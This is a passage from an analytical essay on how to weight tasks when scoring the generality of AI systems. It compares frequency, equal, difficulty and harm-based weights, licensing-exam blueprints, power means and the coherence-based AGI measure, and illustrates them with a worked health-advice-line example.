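Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines perform, and αᵢ is the task's importance. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. As σ approaches 0, tasks combine only in fixed proportions, like the interviews and drafts. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is between 0 and 1, every task is a weak link, and total output stays finite as long as some tasks remain limited.

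With σ = 1/2 and two equally important tasks, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If a machine then raises Y₁ without limit while Y₂ stays at 1, the first fraction shrinks toward zero and output at most doubles, to 2.

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. They argue that σ should be no higher than estimates of how easily machines can replace labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They also see the falling income share of computers as a sign that σ is below 1. The exact value matters a great deal. The next table shows the factor by which output would multiply if machines performed 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts, assuming that all tasks start with equal costs.

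| σ | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 (no gain) | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

The middle column comes from Jones and Tonetti's expression 20^(σ/(1 − σ)). The right-hand column is 20 times larger because each remaining task gets 20 times as much labour. The 20-fold limit holds only for fixed proportions, so the gain can be larger if extra analysis can make up even slightly for fewer interviews per report.

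### Cost shares work for small changes

In this model, the right weight for a small improvement in a task is the task's *cost share*, its share of total spending. If software has a cost share of 2% and software output rises by 1%, total output rises by about 0.02%. Cost shares are the right weights because firms already divide their spending so that an extra dollar adds about as much output on one task as on another, so spending reflects the value of a little more of each task.

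For a large improvement, the cost share is a poor weight because it changes along the way. The more plentiful software becomes, the less an extra unit adds. A hundredfold increase in software is a rise of 9,900%, and 2% of that would nearly triple total output. Jones and Tonetti show that even unlimited software would do far less. With s for the cost share of the tasks that machines perform without limit, they get:

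new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s = 2% and σ = 0.3, output rises by about 0.9%. A second calculation, which assumes unlimited productivity at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, gives a gain of 18%. Both calculations leave the freed workers idle, so the gains would be larger if those workers moved to other tasks.

Cost shares mislead even more when a task's output falls. If a task with a cost share of 2%, again with σ = 0.3, loses 90% of its output and nothing else changes, its cost share implies a 1.8% loss in total output, but the formula gives a loss of about 51%. If the task stops altogether, total output falls to zero. An unlimited supply of the same task would add only 0.9% to total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies this reasoning to risk and argues that damage to one link can be very costly, for instance if someone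 uses a powerful AI system to hack the financial system.

How much failure on an essential task should count against an AI system depends largely on whether people are available to take over. If a person steps in, the task still gets done and the failure takes up only that person's time. But a claim that the system could run the whole operation alone is false if there is one essential task it can't do, however small that task's share of total costs.

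When an AI system does a task, an expert often still has to check the result. In GDPval, experts took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If an expert has to review everything, even a model that produced perfect work instantly would speed up the job less than fourfold. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) estimated that, after allowing for review and for redoing unsatisfactory work, using it made an expert only 1.12 times as fast.

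Jones and Tonetti's history of automation also suggests that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than their skill at a fixed set. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the ones they already did, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared. With σ = 0.1, the figure is 57%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model assumes weak links and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks had been automated.

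Forecasts differ on how long the remaining weak links will last. In Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and no task stays out of reach, growth explodes around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to the importance economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. The stage at which AI does 95% of the work and people do the rest could be short on that forecast, but it could last for decades on Jones and Tonetti's slower path. In that case, a score based on cost shares would be a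 poor measure of how much the missing 5% was holding back.

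## Counting every kind of task equally, and weighting by difficulty

Weighting by frequency or economic value gives most rare tasks very little weight. Equal weighting avoids this by giving each of n kinds of task a weight of 1/n. In the health-advice example, suicidal callers then count as much as letters, even though letters come up 300 times as often.

The case for equal weights is that if generality means range, an evaluator should count how many different kinds of task a system can do, regardless of how often it does each one. A woman who speaks ten languages still speaks ten if she uses nine of them only on holiday. Equal weights also produce sensible scores for the office with fifty kinds of task. System A, which can do only the five most common kinds, drops from 90% to 10%, while the evenly capable system B stays at 85%.

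### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known score built on equal weights. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Like *From Checklists to Clusters*, the paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but it gives each one 10% of the total to favour breadth. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

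| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
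| Long-term memory storage | Remembering what happened in earlier sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, following a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no later model. Anyone can grade a newer one, but the framework describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so two graders may get different totals.

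Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure because narrow technologies can make a lot of money. Their example is the iPhone, which has generated billions without being generally intelligent. This is a good objection to defining AGI by profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did when they considered a threshold of $100 billion. It is weaker against weighting tasks by value, because an iPhone can't do most of the tasks that people get paid for and would score close to zero.

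They acknowledge that their weights are "one of many possible configurations" and warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and criticises the use of a plain average. Their own analogy supports this criticism, since it compares a mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back. A sum doesn't reflect that limit, because ten points for mathematics can make up for zero points for memory.

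The weights are equal only at the top level. Within reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) gets 4% of the total and planning gets 1%, the same as reacting quickly to a single expected signal. Avoiding invented facts gets 4% and fluency, which includes listing palindromes, gets 6%, though a health service would probably want those two weights swapped.

The abilities also overlap, so a single gap can lower the score by more than 10 points. A system that handles text perfectly but can't process images or sound loses 20 points for vision and hearing and another 8 in working memory, where most of the tests involve sounds or images. Its score can't exceed 72%.

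Hendrycks and colleagues measure abilities rather than finished work, partly because developers can use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses. For example, a system without long-term memory can reread weeks of notes before each answer. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An evaluator who counts completed tasks would give the system credit whenever the workaround succeeded.

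Weighting the ten abilities equally doesn't give rare tasks an equal share. People use all ten abilities every day, and the knowledge tests cover only what most well-educated adults have come across. Recognising a rare disease and handling calls from suicidal people therefore count only through tests of more basic skills. Systems X and Y could have the same AGI score and still differ as much as they do on the health line. To make rare tasks count equally, an evaluator has to list them as separate kinds of task, and the score then depends on how the evaluator divides them.

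### Splitting one kind of task into five

With five equally weighted kinds of task, X scores 70.8% and Y scores 85.0%. Now suppose the evaluator decides that "letters" is too crude a category and replaces it with appointment letters, referrals, reminders, insurance letters and replies to complaints. X succeeds on 99% of each. There are now nine kinds of task, and five of them are letters:

(5 × 99 + 95 + 80 + 30 + 50) / 9 = 83.3

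X has gained 12.5 points without getting better at any task. Y rises too, but only to 89.4%, so its lead over X shrinks from 14 points to 6.

A different split reverses the ranking. If the evaluator leaves letters undivided and splits common complaints into coughs, fevers, rashes, headaches, earaches, sore throats, back pain, stomach upsets and minor burns, X scores 85.7% and Y 85.0%. An evaluator could just as reasonably split suicidal callers into five groups by age or immediate danger, and X would then drop to 61.6%.

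An old rule in probability theory has the same problem. It gives every possibility an equal chance when there is no reason to favour one, so the probabilities depend on how someone lists the possibilities.

How abilities are grouped also affects scores under *A Definition of AGI*. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* describes that framework with memory storage and retrieval under a single heading, which leaves nine headings. Averaging those nine equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. The effect is larger for social skills. Social cognition is one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, so equal weights would give it 10%. *A Definition of AGI* spreads social skills across several abilities and gives 2% to the one test devoted to working out what other people believe.

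### What could justify one division over another

An evaluator has to restrict the list of tasks, because one could invent endless kinds. Counting the vowels in a telephone directory backwards is one kind, and counting only every third vowel is another. If the list were unrestricted and every kind counted equally, tasks that nobody wants done would outweigh the rest.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as one ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory draws on more than a century of this work. Its great advantage is that psychologists drew up the categories long before anyone could have chosen them to make an AI system look good.

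The drawback of factor analysis is that it describes how people differ from one another, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Machines may also lack the links between abilities that are found in people. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which in a person would be a sign of a neurological disorder.

An evaluator could therefore group tasks by how AI systems perform on them, treating two tasks as the same kind if success on one reliably predicted success on the other. X does equally well on all five sorts of letter, and so does Y, so letters should count once under this rule. If another system wrote perfect referrals but botched every reply to a complaint, referrals and replies to complaints would need separate entries. The nine common complaints should also count once if success rates on them rise and fall together,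 which would put Y back in the lead. This is probably the best defence against arbitrary splitting, but the evaluator has to redo the grouping as systems change, and the result depends on which systems are compared.

Tasks can also be divided by the professional training they require. If nurses need a separate course to handle suicidal callers but not to treat earaches, the service has a reason to list suicidal callers separately. This division suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a system can replace staff, but it carries over the way people happen to have divided up their work.

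A hierarchy of task groups can limit the damage from a bad choice of how to divide the tasks. The evaluator fixes the weights of a few broad groups and divides each group's weight among its members. If letters have a fifth of the total weight, splitting them into five kinds gives each kind a twenty-fifth, and X's score stays at 70.8%. As a related safeguard, METR reduces the weight of each task in a large family of similar ones. The evaluator still has to justify the broad groups, so it helps to settle them before seeing any results and to publish the scores under several plausible divisions.

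### Averaging over levels of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo proposed a different way to organise the list in his 2014 note. The evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty, finds the average success rate at each level, and then combines the levels:

Ψ = Σ w(h) · Ψ(h)

Here h is a level of difficulty, Ψ(h) is the system's average success on tasks at that level, and w(h) is the level's weight. The evaluator no longer needs a probability for every task, only a rule for choosing tasks within each level.

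The idea comes from the C-test, an earlier intelligence test in which people or programs continue a sequence of letters. Its score weights each level by h raised to a power e. If e is 0, all levels count equally. If e is 1, level 4 counts twice as much as level 2, and if e is 2, it counts four times as much. Applied to the difficulty ratings in the health-advice example, and divided by the sum of the weights, the rule gives:

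| Power e | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 82.3 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 80.5 |

Hernández-Orallo objects that weighting tasks by their simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, makes easy problems count for more than hard ones. He thinks most people would want hard problems to count for more, or at least as much, though this is an intuition he doesn't prove. He also describes two systems with the same total score, one better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, and says that which strength matters more depends on the evaluator's interests.

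Sorting by difficulty protects the score from some arbitrary splitting of tasks. All five kinds of letter belong to level 1, where X still averages 99%, so its total doesn't change. But the weights within a level can still leave a rare task counting for almost nothing. If level 4 contains 2 suicidal callers and 98 people with chest pain, and the evaluator weights them by frequency, the suicidal callers get only 2% of that level's weight.

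### Separating capability from generality

An average score can't distinguish a system that is moderately good at every task from one that does well on most tasks and fails completely at others. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, compares two agents tested on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, and the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the variance of their scores differs (0.002 against 0.16). Variance is a fair measure of generality only if the tasks are equally hard. A system that succeeds at easy tasks and fails at very hard ones will also have a high variance, but that pattern doesn't show a lack of generality.

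He therefore defines generality as success on a wide range of tasks *up to* some level of difficulty. With s(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system can do, the calculation is:

- capability: C = ∫ s(h) dh, the area under the curve of success against difficulty
- difficulty-weighted area: M = ∫ h · s(h) dh
- spread: √(2M − C²)
- generality: 1 / spread

Take three invented systems and tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

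| System | What it can do | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Q | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| R | Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For P, M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. All three systems have the same capability, but only P has no gaps below its limit. An evaluator who knows that limit can predict all of P's successes and failures. Generality has to be reported alongside capability, though, because a system that can do every trivial task and nothing else also has infinite generality.

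Surprisingly, X scores higher than Y on generality for the health line, even though Y is more capable. If each difficulty rating stands for a band one unit wide, capability is 3.54 for X and 4.25 for Y, while generality is 0.81 for X and 0.65 for Y. X fails mostly on the hardest tasks, whereas Y fails on 15% of common complaints and still succeeds on 70% of rare diagnoses. Dividing each system's spread by that of an equally capable system with no preference for easy tasks gives 54% for X and 87% for Y, so X still ranks as more general.

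The formula therefore ranks X as the more general system even though it fails half of all suicidal callers, because those calls are rated as difficult and failures on hard tasks count little against a system. This ranking is useful to a manager who plans to send every hard call to a person, since X's failures are easier to anticipate, but it is a poor reason to let X answer calls without human backup.

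Hernández-Orallo points out that capability also depends on the scale used for difficulty. Suppose difficulty is the time a person needs, and the tasks take from one minute to four hours. One system can do every task that takes up to an hour, and another can do half the tasks of every length. Measured in minutes, their capabilities are about 60 and 120. On a scale where each doubling of time adds one unit, they are about 5.9 and 4.0, so the first system is now ahead. Hernández-Orallo prefers scales whose units can be meaningfully added, but minutes and doublings both arguably qualify.

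### Rare tasks and difficult tasks

Weighting by difficulty looks like a way to rescue rare tasks, and in the health-advice example it is one, because the three rarest kinds of task also have the highest difficulty ratings. But rarity is about how often a task comes up, and difficulty is about how hard it is to do. All four combinations occur on a health line:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Giving a clinic's opening hours | Judging by telephone whether chest pain comes from the heart |
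| Rare | Telling someone bitten by an escaped cobra to call an ambulance | Recognising a disease that most doctors never see |

Weighting by difficulty or by frequency gives the cobra call almost no weight, although a wrong answer could kill someone. Equal weighting would give it more, but only if someone had included snakebites in the list of tasks. The chest-pain calls get substantial weight under both difficulty and frequency, so most schemes would give them enough weight.

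If the nurses who rated the tasks found calls from suicidal people easier than expected, and rated their difficulty 1 instead of 4, the calls would drop from 26.7% to 8.3% of the total weight, even though the callers would be in just as much danger.

Rare tasks tend to be harder, since people and AI systems both get less practice at them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models did best in areas with vast amounts of training data, such as general knowledge and mathematics. A task can therefore be hard because it is rare, and become easier with more examples. Other tasks, such as forecasting share prices, stay hard however often they come up.

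### Hard for people, hard for AI

A difficulty rating also depends on who is attempting the task. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that almost no one could solve, but OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Weighting tasks by how hard people find them would give such problems a very large weight and make AI systems look correspondingly impressive.

ARC-AGI-3 was, for a time, the opposite case. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Every leading AI system scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard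 version and 99.9% with an adapter that lets it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard reports that, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

A task that was almost impossible for AI in spring was fairly easy by autumn, though how easy depended on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This suggests that the games were hard for AI mostly because it had to discover the rules.

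Weights based on how hard tasks are for AI systems would need constant revision. They would also have a flaw similar to that of current prices, because a task would lose weight as soon as systems learned to do it.

Developers could manipulate such weights. Suppose 8 of 10 systems can do task A and only 2 can do task B, so B counts as harder. If a developer then enters 20 variants of a specialised system that does B but not A, 8 of 30 systems can do A and 22 can do B. A now counts as harder, although neither task has changed.

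### Defining difficulty without a person or an AI system

Hernández-Orallo has a definition that avoids this trap because it mentions no existing person or system. The difficulty of a task is the length in bits of the shortest program that does it well enough:

difficulty = min { length of program : expected result ≥ 1 − ε }

Results run from 0 to 1, and ε is the shortfall the evaluator will accept. The formula measures the solution, not the task. A huge maze may take a long program to describe, but it is easy if following the left-hand wall leads to the exit. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the length of the description, so the same maze would count as complex under them.

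Under this definition, a program of 80 bits can't do any task with a difficulty above 80, because a task's difficulty is at most the length of any program that does it. Every system's success therefore falls to zero above some level of difficulty, so the evaluator can give all levels the same weight and still get a finite total.

Some evidence suggests that difficulty calculated in roughly this way matches what people find hard. The C-test used a related measure, which also takes running time into account, to rate its letter sequences. People succeeded less often as the calculated difficulty rose, and hardly ever from level 8 onwards. Their scores also correlated with their IQ results. Hernández-Orallo calls these findings preliminary, and continuing a letter sequence is a very different task from calming a frightened caller.

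However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, which limits how far a task's measured difficulty can differ between them. If the limit is 1,000 bits, tasks with difficulties of 10,000 and 20,000 bits will keep the same order in both languages, but tasks with difficulties of 100 and 600 bits may swap places. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that very small values are unstable. He also suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 bits would be enough for testing, a range where the choice of language could matter a great deal.

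Choosing a language also means assuming what the solver already knows. In a language with no built-in knowledge, a program that comforts someone in distress would have to contain English, a fair amount of psychology and some idea of what it is like to be alive. In a language that already included all this, the program might be short. People start with that knowledge and a blank computer does not, so the order of difficulty would be different for each. A definition of difficulty therefore seems to need an assumption about what the solver starts with, even if it doesn't name a solver.

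Difficulty can also be impractical to calculate. Critics of the method, quoted by Hernández-Orallo, say that calculating the difficulty of one 15-symbol C-test program meant running more than 2 trillion others. He replies that good tests are worth the effort, since the designers have to do the work only once. But a health service has no way to find the shortest program that can talk to a suicidal caller. It would have to ask its nurses to rate the calls, and their ratings would only measure how hard the calls are for nurses.

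## Weighting by the cost of failure, and setting minimum standards

Neither frequency nor difficulty gives much weight to a rare, easy emergency such as the snakebite call. An evaluator who cares about the damage can weight tasks by the damage itself. The *criticality* of a kind of task is how much harm follows when someone does it badly. Multiplying it by frequency gives the last weighting in the health-advice example:

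wᵢ = fᵢhᵢ / Σ fⱼhⱼ

Here f is the number of cases and h is the average harm per failure. With these weights, the score has a simple meaning:

S = 1 − (expected harm / harm if every case failed)

If a system failed in all 1,000 cases on the health line, it would cause 19,250 units of harm. System X causes 44% of that and system Y 13%, so they score 56% and 87%.

Nobody can show that failing a suicidal caller is 5,000 times as bad as botching a letter rather than 2,000 times, but ranking X and Y doesn't require that precision. Dividing the harm figures for rare diagnoses and suicidal callers by ten raises X from 56% to 78%, but Y still leads at 84%. X takes the lead only if both figures are more than about 32 times too high.

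Extreme guesses cause more trouble. Suppose someone adds a task that comes up once in 10 million cases and estimates that each failure would do 10 billion units of harm. That task would take 98% of the total weight, so the score would depend almost entirely on those two estimates, which nobody can check.

Engineers have a similar difficulty with "criticality", their term for a combination of how severe a failure is and how often it happens. A US military standard, MIL-STD-1629A, gives formulas for it, but DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report*, a guide to failure-analysis software, warns that the resulting numbers can't be compared across severity classes. The standard's alternative is a matrix that sorts possible failures by severity class. Engineers who use the matrix don't have to decide how many minor injuries equal one death, but they don't get a total score.

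### How licensing boards plan their exams

Professional licensing faced this problem long before AI evaluation did. *Educational Measurement* (2026) quotes a definition of professional regulation as activity that protects the public by reducing or eliminating the harms of practice. Kane's *The Role of Licensure Tests* describes licensing tests as protection against the risk of admitting people who lack the knowledge, skills and judgment to practise safely. An exam that copied the mix of cases in a doctor's ordinary week would barely test emergencies.

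In 1989, Michael Kane and three colleagues proposed combining frequency and criticality in exam plans by multiplying them. A task then gets a large share of the exam if it is both common and dangerous, and a small share if it is neither.

*Developing Content Domain Weights for the 2025 Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Newton, 2025) describes how the American Board of Family Medicine planned its current exams. The board invited 2,000 practising family doctors to rate 202 clinical activities. They rated how often they expected to do each one, on five steps from "rarely" to "daily", and how much risk a patient would face if a doctor handled it badly, on four steps from minimal to extreme. A statistical model turned 927 sets of ratings into two scales, correcting for people who tend to give high or low ratings. The board then averaged each activity's frequency weight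 and harm weight, whereas some other boards multiply them.

Averaging and multiplying can give very different results, as the numbers from the health line show:

| Kind of task | Share of cases | Share of harm per failure | Average of the two | Frequency × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 60.0% | 0.02% | 30.0% | 3.1% |
| Common complaints | 33.0% | 0.09% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Drug questions | 6.0% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
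| Rare diagnoses | 0.8% | 9.0% | 4.9% | 20.8% |
| Suicidal callers | 0.2% | 90.0% | 45.1% | 51.9% |

Averaging still gives letters 30% of the weight, although they account for only 3% of the potential harm from failures. It would also give a large weight to a disastrous event that never happens.

The board's rating scales reduce the differences further, as O*NET's do. This works for an exam, which needs at least a few questions on every topic, but it doesn't measure harm avoided.

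The board rounded the results to the nearest 5%. According to AMBOSS's *2026 ABFM Exam Blueprint*, an exam-preparation guide, 20% of the questions cover emergent and urgent care, 35% cover acute care and diagnosis, and 25% cover chronic care. The ratings only adjusted a baseline that depended on how many activities the board had listed in each area, so the plan is open to the same splitting problem as equal weighting.

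O'Neill and colleagues found that most doctors ranked the activities by risk in much the same way, apparently whether or not they performed them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rate the criticality of AI tasks, though agreement doesn't prove that the doctors were right. Measurement Research Associates, a testing consultancy, reports research suggesting that practitioners are the best judges of frequency but that criticality may be better left to experts. The weights can also depend on the method used to set them. *Establishing Weights for Test Plans for Licensure and Certification Examinations* compared expert panels' weights with a statistical model of practitioners' ratings in four medical imaging specialties. The two agreed fairly well on specific imaging procedures and much less on some other parts of the exams.

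The remaining choice is how to balance frequency against criticality. In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) compared seven mixtures of the two, from frequency alone to criticality alone, with the shares that the family medicine board's previous exam gave to its content categories. The correlation was 0.90 for frequency alone and 0.50 for criticality alone. The high correlation is unsurprising because the exam's shares came from earlier frequency data, but the low one shows how different an exam based on criticality alone would have been.

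They conclude that no evidence can settle the right mixture, because that depends on what the board wants the test to measure. Surveys can inform this policy decision, but they need repeating as the work changes. For example, the *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) is part of a series that NCSBN, the organisation behind the US nursing exam, updates every three years.

### Larger weights, higher pass marks and minimum standards

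An evaluator who thinks suicidal callers matter more than letters can express this in three ways, which people often confuse. The table applies each to the health line.

| Device | Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger weight | Suicidal callers get 50% of the total, and the other kinds 12.5% each | 63.0% | 88.8% |
| Higher pass mark | A system passes a kind of task at 80%, or at 99% for suicidal callers, and the evaluator counts the passes | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
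| Minimum standard | A system below 90% with suicidal callers fails outright | Fails | Meets it |

A larger weight makes success with suicidal callers count for more, but success on other tasks can still make up for failures with these callers. If they carry half the total weight, losing one point with them lowers the overall score as much as losing four points on any other single kind of task.

Some licensing exams go further and deduct points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes patient scenarios in the US Medical Licensing Examination whose scoring gave critical errors larger weights and negative points. It also cites exams for air traffic controllers and pilots as examples of attention to critical errors. Airline crews similarly practise engine failures in simulators far more often than they meet them in flight. But correct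 answers can still offset deductions. If a dangerous mistake loses ten points and a correct answer earns one, ten correct answers cancel the deduction.

A pass mark sets how well someone must do a task, which is separate from how much the task counts. Kane (2002) argues that pass marks in licensing exams should be grounded in the requirements of practice. A board might give drug doses only 5% of the questions and still require near-perfect answers on them. If the health line's pass mark for suicidal callers is raised to 99%, X and Y both fall short. X fails half of these callers and Y fails one in twenty, but the count of passes does not reflect the difference. If three passes out of five are enough, both systems are still judged competent.

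A minimum standard prevents a system from making up for failures on one kind of task with successes on others. It is hard to achieve this with weights alone. Suppose calls from suicidal people carry 50% of the weight, and the evaluator wants to reject every system that succeeds on fewer than 90% of them. A system that succeeds on 89% could still score 94.5% overall by being perfect at everything else, so the overall pass mark would have to be about 95%. A system that succeeds on exactly 90% would then have to be perfect at everything else to pass.

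Minimum standards have drawbacks. If the minimum is 90%, a system that scores 89% fails, though callers would hardly notice the difference between it and one that passes. A good system can also fail a test because of an unlucky sample of questions, and the more tests it must pass, the more likely this becomes. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 36% chance of passing them all. A standard can also be so high that it harms the people it is supposed to protect. Rejecting Y for failing one suicidal caller in twenty makes sense if trained nurses do better and are free to answer, but not if the calls would otherwise go unanswered.

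A few minimum standards for tasks where failure does grave and irreversible harm therefore seem easier to defend than one for every task. Evaluators can still use weights for the other tasks.

### Averages that punish weak spots

Between the ordinary average and a strict minimum lies a family of formulas called *power means*:

M = (Σ wᵢsᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far high success rates can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the success rates instead of adding them. With equal weights, X's geometric mean is (99 × 95 × 80 × 30 × 50)^(1/5), or 64.6. As p falls toward minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest success rate.

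| p | Type of mean, with equal weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 64.6 | 84.5 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 57.8 | 83.9 |
| −2.3 | Weak-link formula with σ = 0.3 | 49.8 | 83.1 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 30.0 | 70.0 |

Y's score hardly changes until the last row because its success rates are fairly even. The fourth row uses Jones and Tonetti's formula for economic output, which is a power mean with p = (σ − 1)/σ. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, so the choice of p is partly a factual question, at least when the tasks contribute to a single product. A health line's letters and emergency calls mostly don't, since a bad letter to one patient doesn't affect the advice another receives.

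With a low p, the score depends mostly on the lowest success rate, which may not be on the most dangerous task. X's minimum is 30% because of rare diagnoses. If its success with suicidal callers fell from 50% to 31%, the minimum would stay at 30%. A health adviser that could do everything except recite palindromes would have a minimum of zero if that task were on the list. Power means measure how even the success rates are, so an evaluator concerned with harm still has to choose weights or restrict the list to tasks that matter.

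### The coherence-based measure

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati applies power means to the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate competence in every essential ability. The proposed score averages the power mean over all exponents p from −1 to 1, so it doesn't depend on a single exponent.

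| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The published ability scores for GPT-5 now add up to 57%. GPT-5 scores above 50% on the ordinary average but under 25% on the coherence score. Its ordinary average is more than twice GPT-4's, and its coherence score is about three times GPT-4's.

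Much of that fall comes from GPT-5's zero for memory storage, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39% and its coherence score from 24% to about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish one millionth from 1%, so both results depend heavily on a value chosen for technical convenience.

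The same sensitivity means that a small improvement can raise the score a lot. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average rises by only three points, but its geometric mean jumps from 16% to about 55%. Such a jump is right if memory is a bottleneck for everything else, but the evidence for bottlenecks comes largely from humans.

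Fourati also points out that the coherence score is close to results on some difficult tests. GPT-5 versions scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and scores on easier puzzles would have matched the ordinary average instead.

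A second application, to 17 published benchmarks, includes no scores of zero. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of late 2025, got a coherence score of 67%, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. GPT-5.1 averaged 58%, but its harmonic mean works out at about 11%, largely because it scored 1% on a set of very hard mathematics contest problems. Leaving out that contest raises the harmonic mean to about 28%. A low score on a test that almost everyone fails is weak evidence that a model lacks an essential ability. Scores therefore need a common reference point, such as the performance of a competent adult, before an evaluator uses a strict mean.

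These scores also depend on how finely abilities are divided. When Fourati took weighted geometric means of the skills within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, and its hearing score from 60% to nearly zero. Minimum scores have one advantage over equal weighting, which is that duplicating a task can't change them. But dividing a task more finely can lower the minimum and never raise it, so an evaluator who keeps dividing will eventually find a zero for any system or person.

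### How bad the failures are

So far, each kind of task has had one figure for the harm of a failure, but some failures at the same task do more harm than others. If one system writes a dull legal memo and another writes one that recommends fraud, a score that records only wins and losses counts both simply as losses.

OpenAI's GDPval, the test of professional work described earlier, provides some evidence on how serious a model's failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a human expert's and asked other experts to rate the losing work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". Catastrophic work was work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice that would cause physical injury or insults to a customer. In another 23% of ratings, the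 new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

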